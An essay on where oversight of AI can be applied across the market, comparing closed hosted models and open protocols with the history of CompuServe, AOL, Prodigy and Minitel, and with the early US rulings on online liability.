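# Closed Services or Open Protocols: The Market Structure of AI and Where Oversight Can Be Applied

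## What is being compared, and what makes a chokepoint

Online services were dial-up businesses of the 1980s and 1990s that sold home computer users their own bundle of news, mail, shopping and discussion forums. CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL were the best known in the United States. By the end of the 1990s they had lost to the World Wide Web, which anyone could join without a company's permission, and influence over what people did online passed to other firms, such as search engines and app stores. AI now has a similar mix of closed and open parts. Its most capable models run on servers that their developers control, others are free to download, and shared technical rules connect AI systems to websites and tools. In December 2025, the technology writer John Battelle asked on his site, Battelle Media, whether later histories would place OpenAI, Claude and Gemini beside CompuServe and AOL.

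The structure of the AI market matters to governments as well as investors. A government that wants to stop someone from using AI to break into a hospital's network can rarely reach that person directly, so it works through companies the person depends on. Market structure determines how many such companies there are, what they know about their customers, and whether a customer turned away by one can find another.

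### Closed and open

A walled garden is a service whose owner decides who may enter, what is offered and on what terms. Apple's App Store is an example, since developers need Apple's approval to sell iPhone apps there. An open protocol is a published set of rules for communication that anyone may implement without permission. With email, for example, a Gmail user can write to someone on a university's own mail server because both servers follow the same rules, even if Google and the university have never signed a contract.

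A hosted model is an AI model that stays on servers chosen by its developer. People use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. When someone uses ChatGPT, for example, their messages go to a data centre chosen by OpenAI, which sends back the answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. A clinic could put a copy of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and use it without an internet connection. The licence may still restrict what users do, and the developer may keep its training data and code private. An open-weight model is therefore not necessarily open-source, though journalists often use "open-source" for both.

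An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps for a user, such as calling tools, filling in forms or buying goods. An agent protocol is an open protocol that agents use to communicate with the programs they act on. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in late 2024. As the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly describes it, MCP lets any application use any tool or data source without a custom connection for each pair. For example, an assistant asked to move a dentist's appointment may use MCP to access the user's calendar. Another protocol, x402, lets websites request small payments from agents and lets agents pay them.

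Anthropic's models are closed but its protocol is open, so the two kinds of openness don't always go together. AOL sold connection, content and mail as one package, whereas AI products can combine open and closed parts. A closed model can use an open protocol, and a shop with a closed catalogue can run its assistant on a downloaded open-weight model. O'Reilly argues that open connections keep a market open whether model weights are open or closed. A prediction that "open will win" could therefore be about models or protocols, and readers need to check which.

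### From the chip to the harm

Many companies stand between the factory that makes a chip and a person who comes to harm. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort the supply chain into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications, platforms such as marketplaces and social media, and end users. They classify by role because one company can play several. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs the Gemini app. To compare AI with the online services, it helps to divide the later stages more finely and to leave out data suppliers, who don't see what users do with a finished model.

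| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | Who orders chips, and how many | A sale |
| Cloud, such as Amazon Web Services | Who rents computing power, how much and when | A customer, with immediate effect |
| Model developer, such as OpenAI | Prompts and answers if it hosts the model; nothing once others run a downloaded copy | A prompt or an account, if it hosts the model |
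| Host of other firms' models, or router (a service that passes requests to many models through one API) | The requests that pass through, and the account that pays | A customer, or a model |
| Model hub (a site that distributes open-weight models), such as Hugging Face | Which files people download | A listing, though it cannot recall copies |
| Agent software | Each step the agent takes | A step, or any step without the user's approval |
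| Website or online shop | Visits and orders, and sometimes signs that the visitor is an agent | A visit or a sale |
| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount | A payment |
| User | The purpose of the whole thing | To go ahead |

The parties at the top of the table have the most control but see the least of how their products are used. Chips are general-purpose, so a chip maker that declines an order holds back medical research as much as weapons work. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that intervention this early suits harms that anyone can recognise without context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. They concede that such harms are rare. Whether a fabricated picture of a politician is satire or disinformation, for example, depends on who posts it and where.

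Parties further down know more, but each knows only part of what is happening. If someone asks an agent to order the ingredients of a poison, the model's developer may see the request. The shop sees an order for a chemical with ordinary uses, and the payment network sees an amount and a merchant's name. Curl and Rozenshtein still regard platforms such as shops as the last major chokepoint before harm, because software needs them to obtain anything physical. Shops already turn agents away for their own reasons. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, according to Stratechery (2026), Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter.

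### Seeing, refusing and paying

People often run three tools of oversight together under the word "regulation", although each calls for a different kind of party.

Monitoring means seeing what people do with AI and keeping a record. It requires a party whose systems the activity passes through, but that party doesn't need the power to stop anything. The extra cost is small where a business already measures its customers' activity, as cloud providers do when they meter computing hours and energy for billing. Monitoring reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and a company that trains models on rented machines may worry about exposing its trade secrets.

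Access control means refusing a sale, a request, a download or an account. The party that refuses has to hold something the user needs at that moment, but it can act on very little information. For example, a bank must carry out a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is, before opening an account. A clerk can do this by looking at a passport, without knowing what the customer will buy.

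Liability means making someone pay after a harm. A court needs an identifiable defendant who is within its jurisdiction and has money, and proof that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. A bankrupt start-up or an anonymous programmer who uploads a modified model is therefore a hopeless defendant. Lawyers often look for the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and with AI there are usually several candidates. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that if a patient relies on a chatbot's false medical advice, the developer could have trained a more cautious model, the firm behind the app could have added warnings, and the patient could have checked the advice.

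Liability can prevent some harm, because a firm that expects to pay damages takes more care. It is less effective when a harm is fast, irreversible or larger than the defendant's assets, which is when refusing beforehand is most useful. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own for the most capable models and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Liability also depends on monitoring. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the penalty, so a large fine achieves little if nobody would notice the offence.

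### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Governments enlisted third parties to prevent misconduct long before the internet. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong they did not commit but could have prevented. His gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An auditor is the textbook case, because a company with false accounts needs the auditor's signature to reach investors, and the auditor can refuse to sign.

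Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers must be inadequate, perhaps because nobody can find them. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers are available. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the friction that such duties create for innocent customers.

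He distinguished roles by how much the gatekeeper has to know. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns people away based on simple signs, as a cloud provider does when it checks a new customer's name against a sanctions list. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and influences what the client does, which takes far more knowledge. The developer of a hosted model could come close to being a chaperone if it followed an account's activity over weeks.

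Later scholars have found weak points in gatekeeper theory. Reputation should keep an auditor honest, because one client's fee is worth less than the trust of all the others. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, reviews how this fails in finance. A single client may pay too large a share of the fees, or the market may have no reliable way to tell that a gatekeeper has failed. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people subject to gatekeepers mainly as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights, such as free expression and privacy. That objection is stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for an audit firm with a few hundred clients.

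Two of Kraakman's conditions concern whether the law should enlist anyone at all. The others concern whether a particular party could do the job. Together with a point about numbers they give four tests for a chokepoint, a point that most of an activity must pass and that few parties hold:

1. The parties are few. Kraakman's conditions do not include this, but Curl and Rozenshtein explain why it helps: a regulator can keep watch on a handful of firms, and large firms have compliance staff and a reputation to lose.
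2. They can see the conduct, at a cost they can bear.
3. They can refuse it, and their refusal stops it.
4. Users cannot cheaply go elsewhere.

Whether users can go elsewhere depends partly on law, not just on the number of providers. Three hosts might serve nearly all the users of some open-weight model, but a user rejected by all three could still download it and rent a machine. A country may have thousands of pharmacies, but a patient without a prescription cannot get a prescription drug from any of them, because one rule binds them all. A rule that binds only the established firms may, as Curl and Rozenshtein warn, push activity towards less scrupulous ones. A party that can observe activity but cannot refuse it is still useful for monitoring. Liability requires a further check, because a firm could pass all four tests and still be unable to pay.

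### Three forecasts

One group of writers expects open protocols to win again. *History Rhymes?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures (USV), argues that walled gardens "almost always lose" because more people build and experiment where nobody needs permission. The firm says it is investing in this area. Ragsdale, in *'Open Agentic Commerce' and the end of ads*, likens buying inside ChatGPT to AOL and open payment protocols to the early web. His article promotes AgentCash, a payment service for agents, and its publisher, a16z crypto, invests in blockchain companies. O'Reilly also hopes for an open outcome, and he advertises his company's conference on open-source AI in his essay. Adrian Cox, a Deutsche Bank analyst, makes a related case for open models. In a note that Fortune (2026) reported in July, he recalled that VHS video recorders beat the technically better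 Betamax because JVC licensed the format widely, and argued that open AI likewise need only be good enough, cheaper and everywhere.

The opposite forecast is that closed platforms will win unless governments intervene. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) that companies which grew up on the open internet are now using their control of data, computing power and distribution to dominate AI. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) makes an economic argument that the market for large models could "tip" towards one or a few firms. A summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) describes one mechanism, in which better models attract more users, whose data improve the models further. In February 2026, the analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?*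 that he saw no such winner-takes-all effect at OpenAI.

The third forecast is that some layers will be closed and others open. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects a few closed companies to sell the most capable models at high margins, much as a few companies sell cloud computing today. He expects the open-model economy around them to be worth more in total, but spread thinly over many firms. Stratechery took a compatible view in July 2026, arguing that the leading closed developers will be fine despite Chinese open models and that the United States should make room for open alternatives of its own. Which layers would close is less settled. Lambert expects concentration among the best models, whereas the OECD has found the market for large general-purpose models fairly dynamic in the past three years and sees structural risks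 to competition at several layers of the supply chain.

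## 1979 to 1998: how the closed online services worked, and why they lost to the web

CompuServe had sold computing time to businesses since 1969, and it let hobbyists dial in at night to use the capacity those customers left idle. This grew into a full consumer service in 1979. Simson Garfinkel recounted this history in the magazine *Internet Underground* in January 1996. He put CompuServe at 2.2 million subscribers, AOL at 4 million and Prodigy, a venture of IBM and the retailer Sears, at 1.4 million. All three had just had their best year, but Garfinkel doubted that they would keep their existing form for more than a few years. He was right, although AOL kept growing long after it abandoned that form.

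### A phone call to the company's own computers

A subscriber needed a computer, a telephone line and a modem, a device that turns data into sounds a phone line can carry. The modem dialled a local number, and the service's equipment answered and passed the data over a private network to the company's central computers. By 1996 CompuServe had more than 450 local access points, so 96 percent of Americans could reach it without a long-distance call. CompuServe also rented its network to other businesses, including Visa, which used it to verify card payments. Smaller services leased their networks from telecommunications companies.

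Each service had its own client program, the software on the subscriber's computer that showed the menus and sent the commands. *A Net Before the Web, Part 5* (2017), a history of AOL's forerunners, explains that this software mattered because home modems in the early 1980s could carry little besides text at a reasonable speed. In 1984 a small company called PlayNet put menus, pictures and game boards on a disk that it sent to subscribers, so that only typed words and game moves had to travel over the phone. The company that later became America Online acquired PlayNet's software for a reported $50,000 and used it to open its first service, QuantumLink, in November 1985. CompuServe later published a protocol that let outside programmers write their own client programs for its service, but all of these programs still connected to CompuServe's computers.

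The company also decided what was available to subscribers. It signed contracts with newspapers, magazines, shops and databases, which needed a separate contract with each service they joined. *The World Wide Web Wins the Online Crown* (McCarthy, 1995) describes a common deal in which the publisher supplied all the content, brought its own customers and received 10 percent of the revenue from visitors to its area. Email also stayed within each service. A message between two CompuServe members went from one mailbox to another on CompuServe's computers, and at first a member could not write to a friend on Prodigy.

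Most services charged by the hour. QuantumLink cost $10 a month for a few basic features, plus $3.60 an hour for the chat rooms and games that people joined for. Even at these low prices, many members ran up monthly bills in the hundreds of dollars. CompuServe added fees for items that members retrieved from many of its databases.

### What the owner could log, remove or charge for

Every session ran on the company's machines, so it could record who connected, for how long and which areas they opened. It needed much of that record for billing. Andrew Odlyzko's *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (2000) repeats a story about Steve Case, the head of AOL, and a member who complained that she was being cheated under hourly pricing. Case checked her average monthly use and found that she would pay more under a flat fee of $19.95, but she told him she didn't care.

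The company could also remove things. AOL's staff watched over chat rooms and message boards, deleted posts and cancelled accounts, and critics accused AOL of keeping a secret list of banned words and subjects. (Courts soon had to decide whether CompuServe and Prodigy were liable for what their members posted.)

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), when billing customers AOL added 15 seconds to each session without telling them, then rounded up to the next full minute. A session of 2 minutes and 46 seconds became 3 minutes and 1 second, which AOL billed as 4 minutes. At $2.95 an hour, the customer was charged about 20 cents instead of the 14 cents due for the actual time.

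By the tests for a chokepoint set out earlier, the owner of an online service could see and refuse nearly everything that happened on it. But the owner had no power outside its own network, so a member whom AOL expelled could join CompuServe. That member would lose touch with everyone still on AOL, a loss that grew with AOL's membership.

### How the walls came down

The closed services opened their mail to other networks first. In June 1992 AOL announced an international mail gateway, a system that passes messages between networks. Around autumn 1993 Delphi, a smaller service, gave its members Internet mail and tools for fetching files from distant computers. McCarthy called this a risk at the time, because hardly anyone was asking for Internet access and members who got lost were likely to complain.

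Demand changed with Mosaic, a web browser that appeared in autumn 1993 and showed text and pictures on the same page. The World Wide Web is a system of linked pages stored on many separate computers. Its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, had published the rules for writing and sending the pages, so anyone with a connected computer could add a site, and anyone with a browser could read it.

The online services grew from roughly 1.5 million subscribers in January 1990 to nearly 7 million in April 1995, with six firms holding about 85 percent of the market (Wang, Gallaugher and Vasudevan, 1996, *The Determinants of Network Growth*). In December 1994 Case told AOL's members that the service had passed 1.25 million subscribers and had tripled in a year. *AOL in December, 1994* (Slivka, 2017) reprints his letter and a list of plans that included web access through BookLink, a browser company AOL had acquired.

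Prodigy was the first to offer web access, early in 1995, and more than 200,000 members signed up for it within two weeks. Prodigy had less to lose than its rivals because advertising had always paid for part of its service, so it could put its own pages on the web and perhaps earn more from them. CompuServe paid $102 million for Spry, a maker of Internet software, and planned to rebuild its client program around Internet protocols so that members could run any Internet application. Microsoft opened the Microsoft Network (MSN) as another closed service in August 1995, with Windows 95, but turned it towards the web within months.

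Hourly pricing gave the services a reason to let members onto the web. An hour a member spent on an outside website earned AOL as much as an hour in its own chat rooms, and AOL owed the website nothing. That reason disappeared in 1996, when AT&T offered its 80 million residential customers unlimited Internet access for $19.95 a month. Time's *AT&T Rewires the Net* reported that AOL's shares fell 15 percent that week. A CompuServe manager had recently said his company was not trying to be an "all-you-can-eat" provider for $20. AOL followed with its own flat fee of $19.95 in December 1996. In 1998 it bought CompuServe, whose yearly sales had exceeded AOL's as recently as 1995.

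### An hourly bill against a flat fee

Under its old plan, AOL charged $9.95 a month for the first five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour, according to CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996). At those rates, a member's monthly bill reached the flat fee of $19.95 at about 8.4 hours, or 17 minutes a day. Anyone who used AOL less than that paid less under the old plan.

Odlyzko gives AOL's average daily use per customer for each quarter, which makes it possible to work out the bill of a member with exactly average habits:

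| Quarter | Minutes a day | Hours in a 30-day month | Old plan | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 1996 | 14 | 7 | $15.85 | $19.95 |
| January to March 1997 | 31 | 15.5 | $40.93 | $19.95 |
| January to March 2000 | 64 | 32 | $89.60 | $19.95 |

In the summer of 1996, this member would have paid $4.10 a month more under the flat fee than under hourly billing. Half a year later, without hourly charges, average use had more than doubled, and at that level the flat fee was a bargain. AOL moved members to the new plan automatically unless they objected. Consumer groups called this misleading, though most of the complaints that followed were about something else.

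Many AOL subscribers could not get through. AOL had expected use to rise by half, its spokesman told The Harvard Crimson (*America Off Line*), but it doubled. The Independent reported that only 3.5 percent of subscribers could be online at once. If members average 14 minutes online a day, about 1 percent are online at an average moment. At 31 minutes the share is 2.2 percent, and the peak was well above that because most people dialled in the evening. The attorneys general of 36 states started proceedings, and AOL offered refunds to its 8 million members.

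### Testing the explanations

Writers have offered at least five reasons why the closed services lost: publishing on the web was cheap, publishers got a poor deal inside the services, many firms competed to sell Internet access, people preferred flat prices, and the Internet gained from network effects. All five contain some truth, but they differ in how well they fit the order of events and in whether the open network also won where those conditions were absent.

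Cheap publishing on the web is the explanation that best fits the order of events. Prodigy and AOL both opened to the web in 1995, well before AOL adopted its flat fee, and McCarthy wrote in March of that year that the big services had realised they could never match the web's capacity to produce content. The Nation's *America Online* counts 23,500 websites in 1995 and more than 2 million in 1998, too many for any company to have signed a contract with each. One publisher, the theatre magazine Playbill, ran separate forums on several online services, so theatre lovers on AOL couldn't talk to those on Prodigy. In 1997 it closed its AOL channel and put a single set of forums on its own website, where anyone with a browser could join.

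Ted Leonsis, who ran AOL's online service, thought at the time that the web was an "anti-market" in which no money changed hands, because the browsers and sites were free and most people surfed from work at their employers' expense. This was largely true in 1995, but he left out that investors would pay for the sites in the meantime. In August 1995 Netscape, a browser company, sold shares to the public, and a long investment boom followed. Publishing on the web was cheap partly because investors were willing to lose money on it. Each new site made an Internet connection more worth having, and each new connection made it more worthwhile to build a site. Digitopoly's *Twenty Years of the Commercial Internet (Part 2)* (2015) describes this as a network effect at the level of the whole economy.

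The poor deal for publishers explains less of the closed services' failure than it seems to. Ten percent was a small share, but even that much of AOL's hourly fees was more than most websites earned in 1995. Playbill left because of the duplicated work, not because of its share of the revenue. France provides stronger evidence, because publishers there kept about two-thirds of the revenue and the system still lost to the web.

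Competition among Internet access providers did the most to bring prices down. Greenstein (2007), in *Economic Experiments and Neutrality in Internet Access*, counts over 12,000 local phone numbers for commercial Internet access in the United States by autumn 1996 and more than 65,000 two years later. Entry was cheap enough that one Massachusetts provider, TIAC, started in January 1994 with a handful of maxed-out credit cards. It soon had over 14,000 customers. TIAC sold 100 hours a month for $29, when the same usage on AOL's hourly plan would have cost $290.20.

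Regulation of the telephone network made much of this possible. Providers like TIAC reached their customers over lines that belonged to the local telephone companies. In 1983 the Federal Communications Commission had exempted such providers from the access charges that long-distance companies paid to use those lines. In most of the country, customers could also make local calls without paying by the minute. In *Innovation and the Evolution of Market Structure for Internet Access*, Greenstein credits these inherited rules, along with a computer industry already full of small firms, with helping the new access market grow. Without the web, though, these providers would have had little to sell and would probably have become cheaper versions of AOL.

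People's dislike of metered prices is well documented. In the 1970s the Bell telephone company offered customers a choice of plans for local calls. Most kept the flat rate, including more than 60 percent of those who hardly ever made a call and would have saved the most by switching. They wanted protection against a sudden large bill, they overestimated how much they used the phone, and they didn't want to wonder whether each call was worth the money. A later experiment called INDEX gave 56 people a week of free Internet use and then charged them by the megabyte. Average use fell from 193 megabytes a week to 143 at prices below 1 cent, and to 64 at prices between 1 and 2 cents. At 2 cents, the average person's use in the free week would have cost about $4.

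But the Internet also spread in France, where most users paid for their phone calls by the minute. Odlyzko's figures show 150,000 residential users in September 1996 and 3 million in January 2000, each online for about 16 minutes a day. Americans on AOL were then spending an hour a day online. Flat pricing greatly increased use of the open network, but the network could beat the closed services without it.

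Wang and colleagues found only weak support for network effects among the six biggest online services between March 1990 and April 1995. In theory, these effects should have protected the largest service, because a service is worth more to each member when more people belong to it. Services with larger market shares did charge higher joining fees, as the theory predicts, but monthly and hourly prices showed no clear pattern. Offering a Windows version of the client program was associated with a market share 15 to 19 percentage points higher, and an easier interface and more years in business also helped. Web access made no measurable difference, although the data end just as Prodigy was introducing it.

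*The Evolution of Network Industries* (Campbell-Kelly, Garcia-Swartz and Layne-Farrar, 2008), a study partly funded by Microsoft, covers the online services industry from 1979 to 1995, including its price wars and the displacement of its leader in the early 1990s. The ease with which the leader was displaced suggests that network effects had not locked members in.

Mail gateways weakened whatever lock-in there was. By Garfinkel's figures for the three big services, an AOL member with closed mail could write to 4 million people and a Prodigy member to 1.4 million. Once the services exchanged mail, members of both, like customers of TIAC, could write to all 7.6 million, plus the universities and companies already on the Internet. AOL's size no longer gave its members more people to write to, and each new user, wherever they signed up, added to the value of the Internet as a whole. This helps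 explain why the change was so fast and why nobody managed to reverse it, but not why the services opened their mail in the first place.

Greenstein's account, which he summarised in Digitopoly's *Twenty years of the Commercial Internet* (2015), combines several of these causes. He calls it "innovation from the edges", meaning that people in many places tried out ideas and no single firm decided which ones deserved a chance. This freedom depended on a good deal of coordination, because committees first had to agree on the technical standards. Established firms also tried to control events. Greenstein thinks that the outcome was not inevitable, and that new firms broke through only because those attempts failed. With only one history to study, it is hard to say how much luck was involved.

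### AOL outlived its walls

The simple account, that AOL built a walled garden and the web destroyed it, has the order of events wrong. AOL's subscriber numbers for the first two dates below come from Wang and colleagues. The rest come from Case's letter, Garfinkel, and a January 1997 Los Angeles Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Overloaded AOL Offers Users Refunds*.

| Date | AOL subscribers | State of the walls |
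|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | 180,000 | Mail gateway announced |
| September 1993 | 350,000 | Mosaic about to appear |
| November 1994 | 1.25 million | Web access in preparation |
| December 1995 | 4 million | Web browser inside the service |
| January 1997 | 8 million | Flat fee, unlimited web use |

Most of AOL's growth came after it decided to give its members access to the wider Internet. By 1997, about half of American Internet users went online through AOL, according to The History of the Web. The following year AOL agreed to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion, and in 2000 the stock market valued AOL at more than $150 billion.

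The plan to own what people did online failed. When Leonsis joined AOL in 1994, he saw its competitors as Disney and television, and he wanted franchises that existed nowhere else. But members increasingly used AOL to reach other people's websites. By 1996, AOL was pricing its content separately from the connection. Members who dialled in through AOL paid $19.95, while those who already had an Internet connection from another firm could get all of AOL's own content for $9.95, so about half the full price was now for the phone connection.

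AOL did better than its rivals partly because its service was easy to use and sociable. For instance, it let members choose names made of ordinary words, while CompuServe gave them strings of numbers and letters. Greenstein calls AOL the only firm to attract the mass market with a walled garden, and he notes that many Internet enthusiasts of the time thought its strategy risky. CompuServe and Prodigy failed with a similar approach. MSN survived as a distant second, helped by Microsoft's marketing and willingness to accept losses.

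AOL declined as cable and telephone companies sold broadband over their own lines, because AOL had no lines of its own. By December 2004 about a third of Internet subscribers had broadband, according to the Cato Institute's *Life Support ISPs*, and dial-up providers were merging or leaving the market. AOL had also merged with Time Warner just before online advertising collapsed. AOL's history only partly supports USV's claim that walled gardens "almost always lose". Its closed design lasted about ten years, from 1985 to 1995, but the firm kept growing for several more years before losing its place to the cable and telephone companies.

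### Minitel, a central network with outside publishers

France built a system that fell between a walled garden like AOL and an open network. From 1983 the state telephone administration, later France Télécom, gave households a free terminal called a Minitel, a small screen with a keyboard that plugged into the phone line. The administration had handed out 5 million by 1991, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something over Minitel, compared with 800,000 American households over the Internet.

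To buy a train ticket on France's Minitel, a user dialled a local gateway and typed 3615 SNCF, the code for the national railway. The network then connected the terminal to the railway's own computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* stresses that this was unusual. Britain's Prestel, a similar system, kept all its content on one mainframe at the Post Office. French publishers could use any machine whose output followed the phone company's guidelines. By 1996, about 10,000 companies offered almost 26,000 services.

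France Télécom charged users by the minute on their phone bills through a system called the Kiosk. It kept about a third of the money and passed the rest to the publisher in one lump sum, so a small firm could start up without its own means of collecting payments. Publishers never learned who their customers were, and the phone bill didn't show which services a customer had visited. The OECD credits France Télécom with much of the public's trust in the system, because people already knew the company and it settled disputes.

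The same design gave the state a point of control, because all traffic went through the public network and the authorities had to approve each publisher's computer. After newspapers lobbied, only existing publishers could use the Kiosk. Entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify, and the administration was usually willing to connect them and collect its third. It could ban a service for breaking the law, as it did with some used as marketplaces for prostitution. But it had to follow due process and the service could sue, whereas AOL's members and publishers had no comparable protection.

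Use of the Kiosk services peaked in 1993 at more than 90 million hours. Minitel lasted almost thirty years, far longer than any closed American service, until France Télécom closed it on 30 June 2012, but it was already losing ground to the web by the late 1990s. One reason was that its terminals could do little beyond their original job, whereas AOL's members owned ordinary computers that could run a browser as soon as one came out. Odlyzko thinks this flexibility is why the American firms could become Internet providers. Minitel also had no electronic mail, and its publishers' computers could connect to one another only through the central network.

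Minitel's per-minute charges, which exceeded $100 an hour on some services, kept visits short. The average terminal was used for less than three minutes a day. The charges also rewarded publishers for wasting people's time, and operators of sex chat rooms paid young men to pose as women and keep customers talking. The OECD adds that Minitel's proprietary standards did little to encourage new technology. *Technological national learning in France* argues that the country was slow to adopt the Internet because of its early lead in electronic commerce, and disputes the common view that France Télécom's monopoly was at fault.

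### Conditions for the open network's victory

Minitel had thousands of outside publishers, a generous split of the revenue and fairer rules than AOL, so those things were not enough for a centrally run system to hold off the web. Flat pricing doesn't belong on the list below either, because the Internet spread in France without it. The conditions that remain are these:

1. A newcomer can reach most users without the approval of the firm that serves them, at a cost that a small business or a single person can afford.
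2. Users want variety that thousands of independent suppliers can produce, so a large firm can't match the open network by spending more.
3. Somebody else has paid for the core technology. For the Internet it was largely governments and universities, as *Growth and Development of the Internet in the United States* (2018) points out, and users didn't have to repay them.
4. Many firms sell access to the open network, and the owners of the lines they depend on must carry their traffic at a price that lets them compete.
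5. People who leave a closed service can keep in touch with those who stay, and can use the open network on equipment they already own.
6. The closed firms can't block the open network, and at least some of them earn more by connecting to it than by holding out.

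## 1991 to 2019: where control settled on the open internet

Once members of an online service could open any website, the company that owned the service no longer controlled what they could read. It still controlled what stayed on its own message boards, and American courts had to decide whether that made it responsible for everything members wrote there. Their first two rulings, in cases against CompuServe and Prodigy, made it risky for a company to moderate at all.

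### Two libel suits

Under libel law, a newspaper is a publisher and is legally responsible for everything it prints, while a newsstand is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or should have known that it was selling something libellous.

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the owners of the newsletter Skuttlebut sued CompuServe over remarks in Rumorville, a competing daily newsletter about broadcast journalists. CompuServe's members could read Rumorville in a forum that an outside company managed. Judge Leisure of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York compared CompuServe to a library, a bookshop or a newsstand, which can't examine everything it carries. He held that CompuServe was liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, in a passage that the hackers' magazine Phrack reprinted. CompuServe won because it had not known of them.

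Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and moderated its boards. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on Money Talk, its investment board, that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, had committed criminal fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that checked messages for offensive words, and "board leaders" who enforced the guidelines. These efforts did not cover every message, but according to Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, a collection of case summaries, the attempt at editorial control was enough.

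The Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter June 1995* (1995) pointed out that a trial would still have to decide whether the accusations were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care. The two sides settled that autumn, so there was no trial. Prodigy said it was sorry if the messages had caused any injury, but according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, its lawyers denied that this was an apology. Porush pleaded guilty to fraud in 1999, so the anonymous user had been largely right.

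Together the rulings gave companies a reason not to check what their users posted. Suppose users of a message board post 100 libellous messages in a year and moderators catch 95 of them. Under the Prodigy ruling, the company could owe damages for the five they missed. If it dismissed the moderators, all 100 would appear, but under the CompuServe ruling it would owe nothing for any message it had not been told about. Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers requires legal rules that induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct, and these rulings discouraged them from doing so.

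### Section 230, and a different rule for copyright

Congress overturned the Prodigy ruling in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. A second clause protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. Neither clause protects services from federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

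Section 230 did not explicitly address whether a service was liable for a libel it knew about and left up. That question arose from a hoax in April 1995, when someone posted an advertisement on an AOL board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisement gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, an entry in its treatise on internet law, recounts that he called AOL repeatedly over four days while abusive calls kept coming. Zeran later argued that AOL was at least a distributor and had known about the messages since his first complaint.

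The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reasoning that a company liable for every message it had been warned about would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false. Other courts adopted the same broad reading, including the Florida Supreme Court in *Doe v. AOL*. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critical commentary, objects that the Fourth Circuit found a general aim of promoting free speech in a provision that Congress had written to encourage screening. Zeran's situation supports the objection. AOL could have stopped the harm at little cost, and Zeran could not sue the person who posted the messages because nobody had identified them.

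For copyright, Congress chose almost the same rule that the judges in Zeran's case had feared. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner sends the host a notice in a set form, and the host owes no damages if it removes the material promptly. The user can send a counter-notice denying infringement, and the host may restore the material unless the owner goes to court. Firms that merely carry data owe no damages even if they remove nothing, though a court can order them to block a site or close an account. A message board could therefore ignore a complaint that a post was false but risked damages if it ignored one that a photograph was pirated.

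*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) describes how this worked in practice. The film studios' association wrote to Harvard about infringing material on its network. Harvard traced the material to a student's own computer in a dormitory and threatened the student with sanctions. Specialised firms soon searched for copies and sent notices in bulk. A recipient had little to gain from checking whether a notice was justified, because a lawsuit from a film studio would hurt it far more than wrongly removing a student's file.

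Both laws left companies the power to refuse. Under Section 230, a service could delete as much or as little as it liked, so decisions about most speech on its boards became business decisions.

### Two hundred newsgroups

Immunity under American law gave CompuServe little protection in Germany, where it had an office in Munich. In December 1995, German authorities investigating child pornography drew the company's attention to about 200 newsgroups, public discussion boards that circulated among thousands of computers across the internet. CompuServe could not block them for its German members alone, so it blocked them for everyone. American members lost access to discussions that were legal in the United States because a prosecutor in Bavaria had objected to them. After protests, CompuServe restored most of the groups early in 1996 and offered parents filtering software instead.

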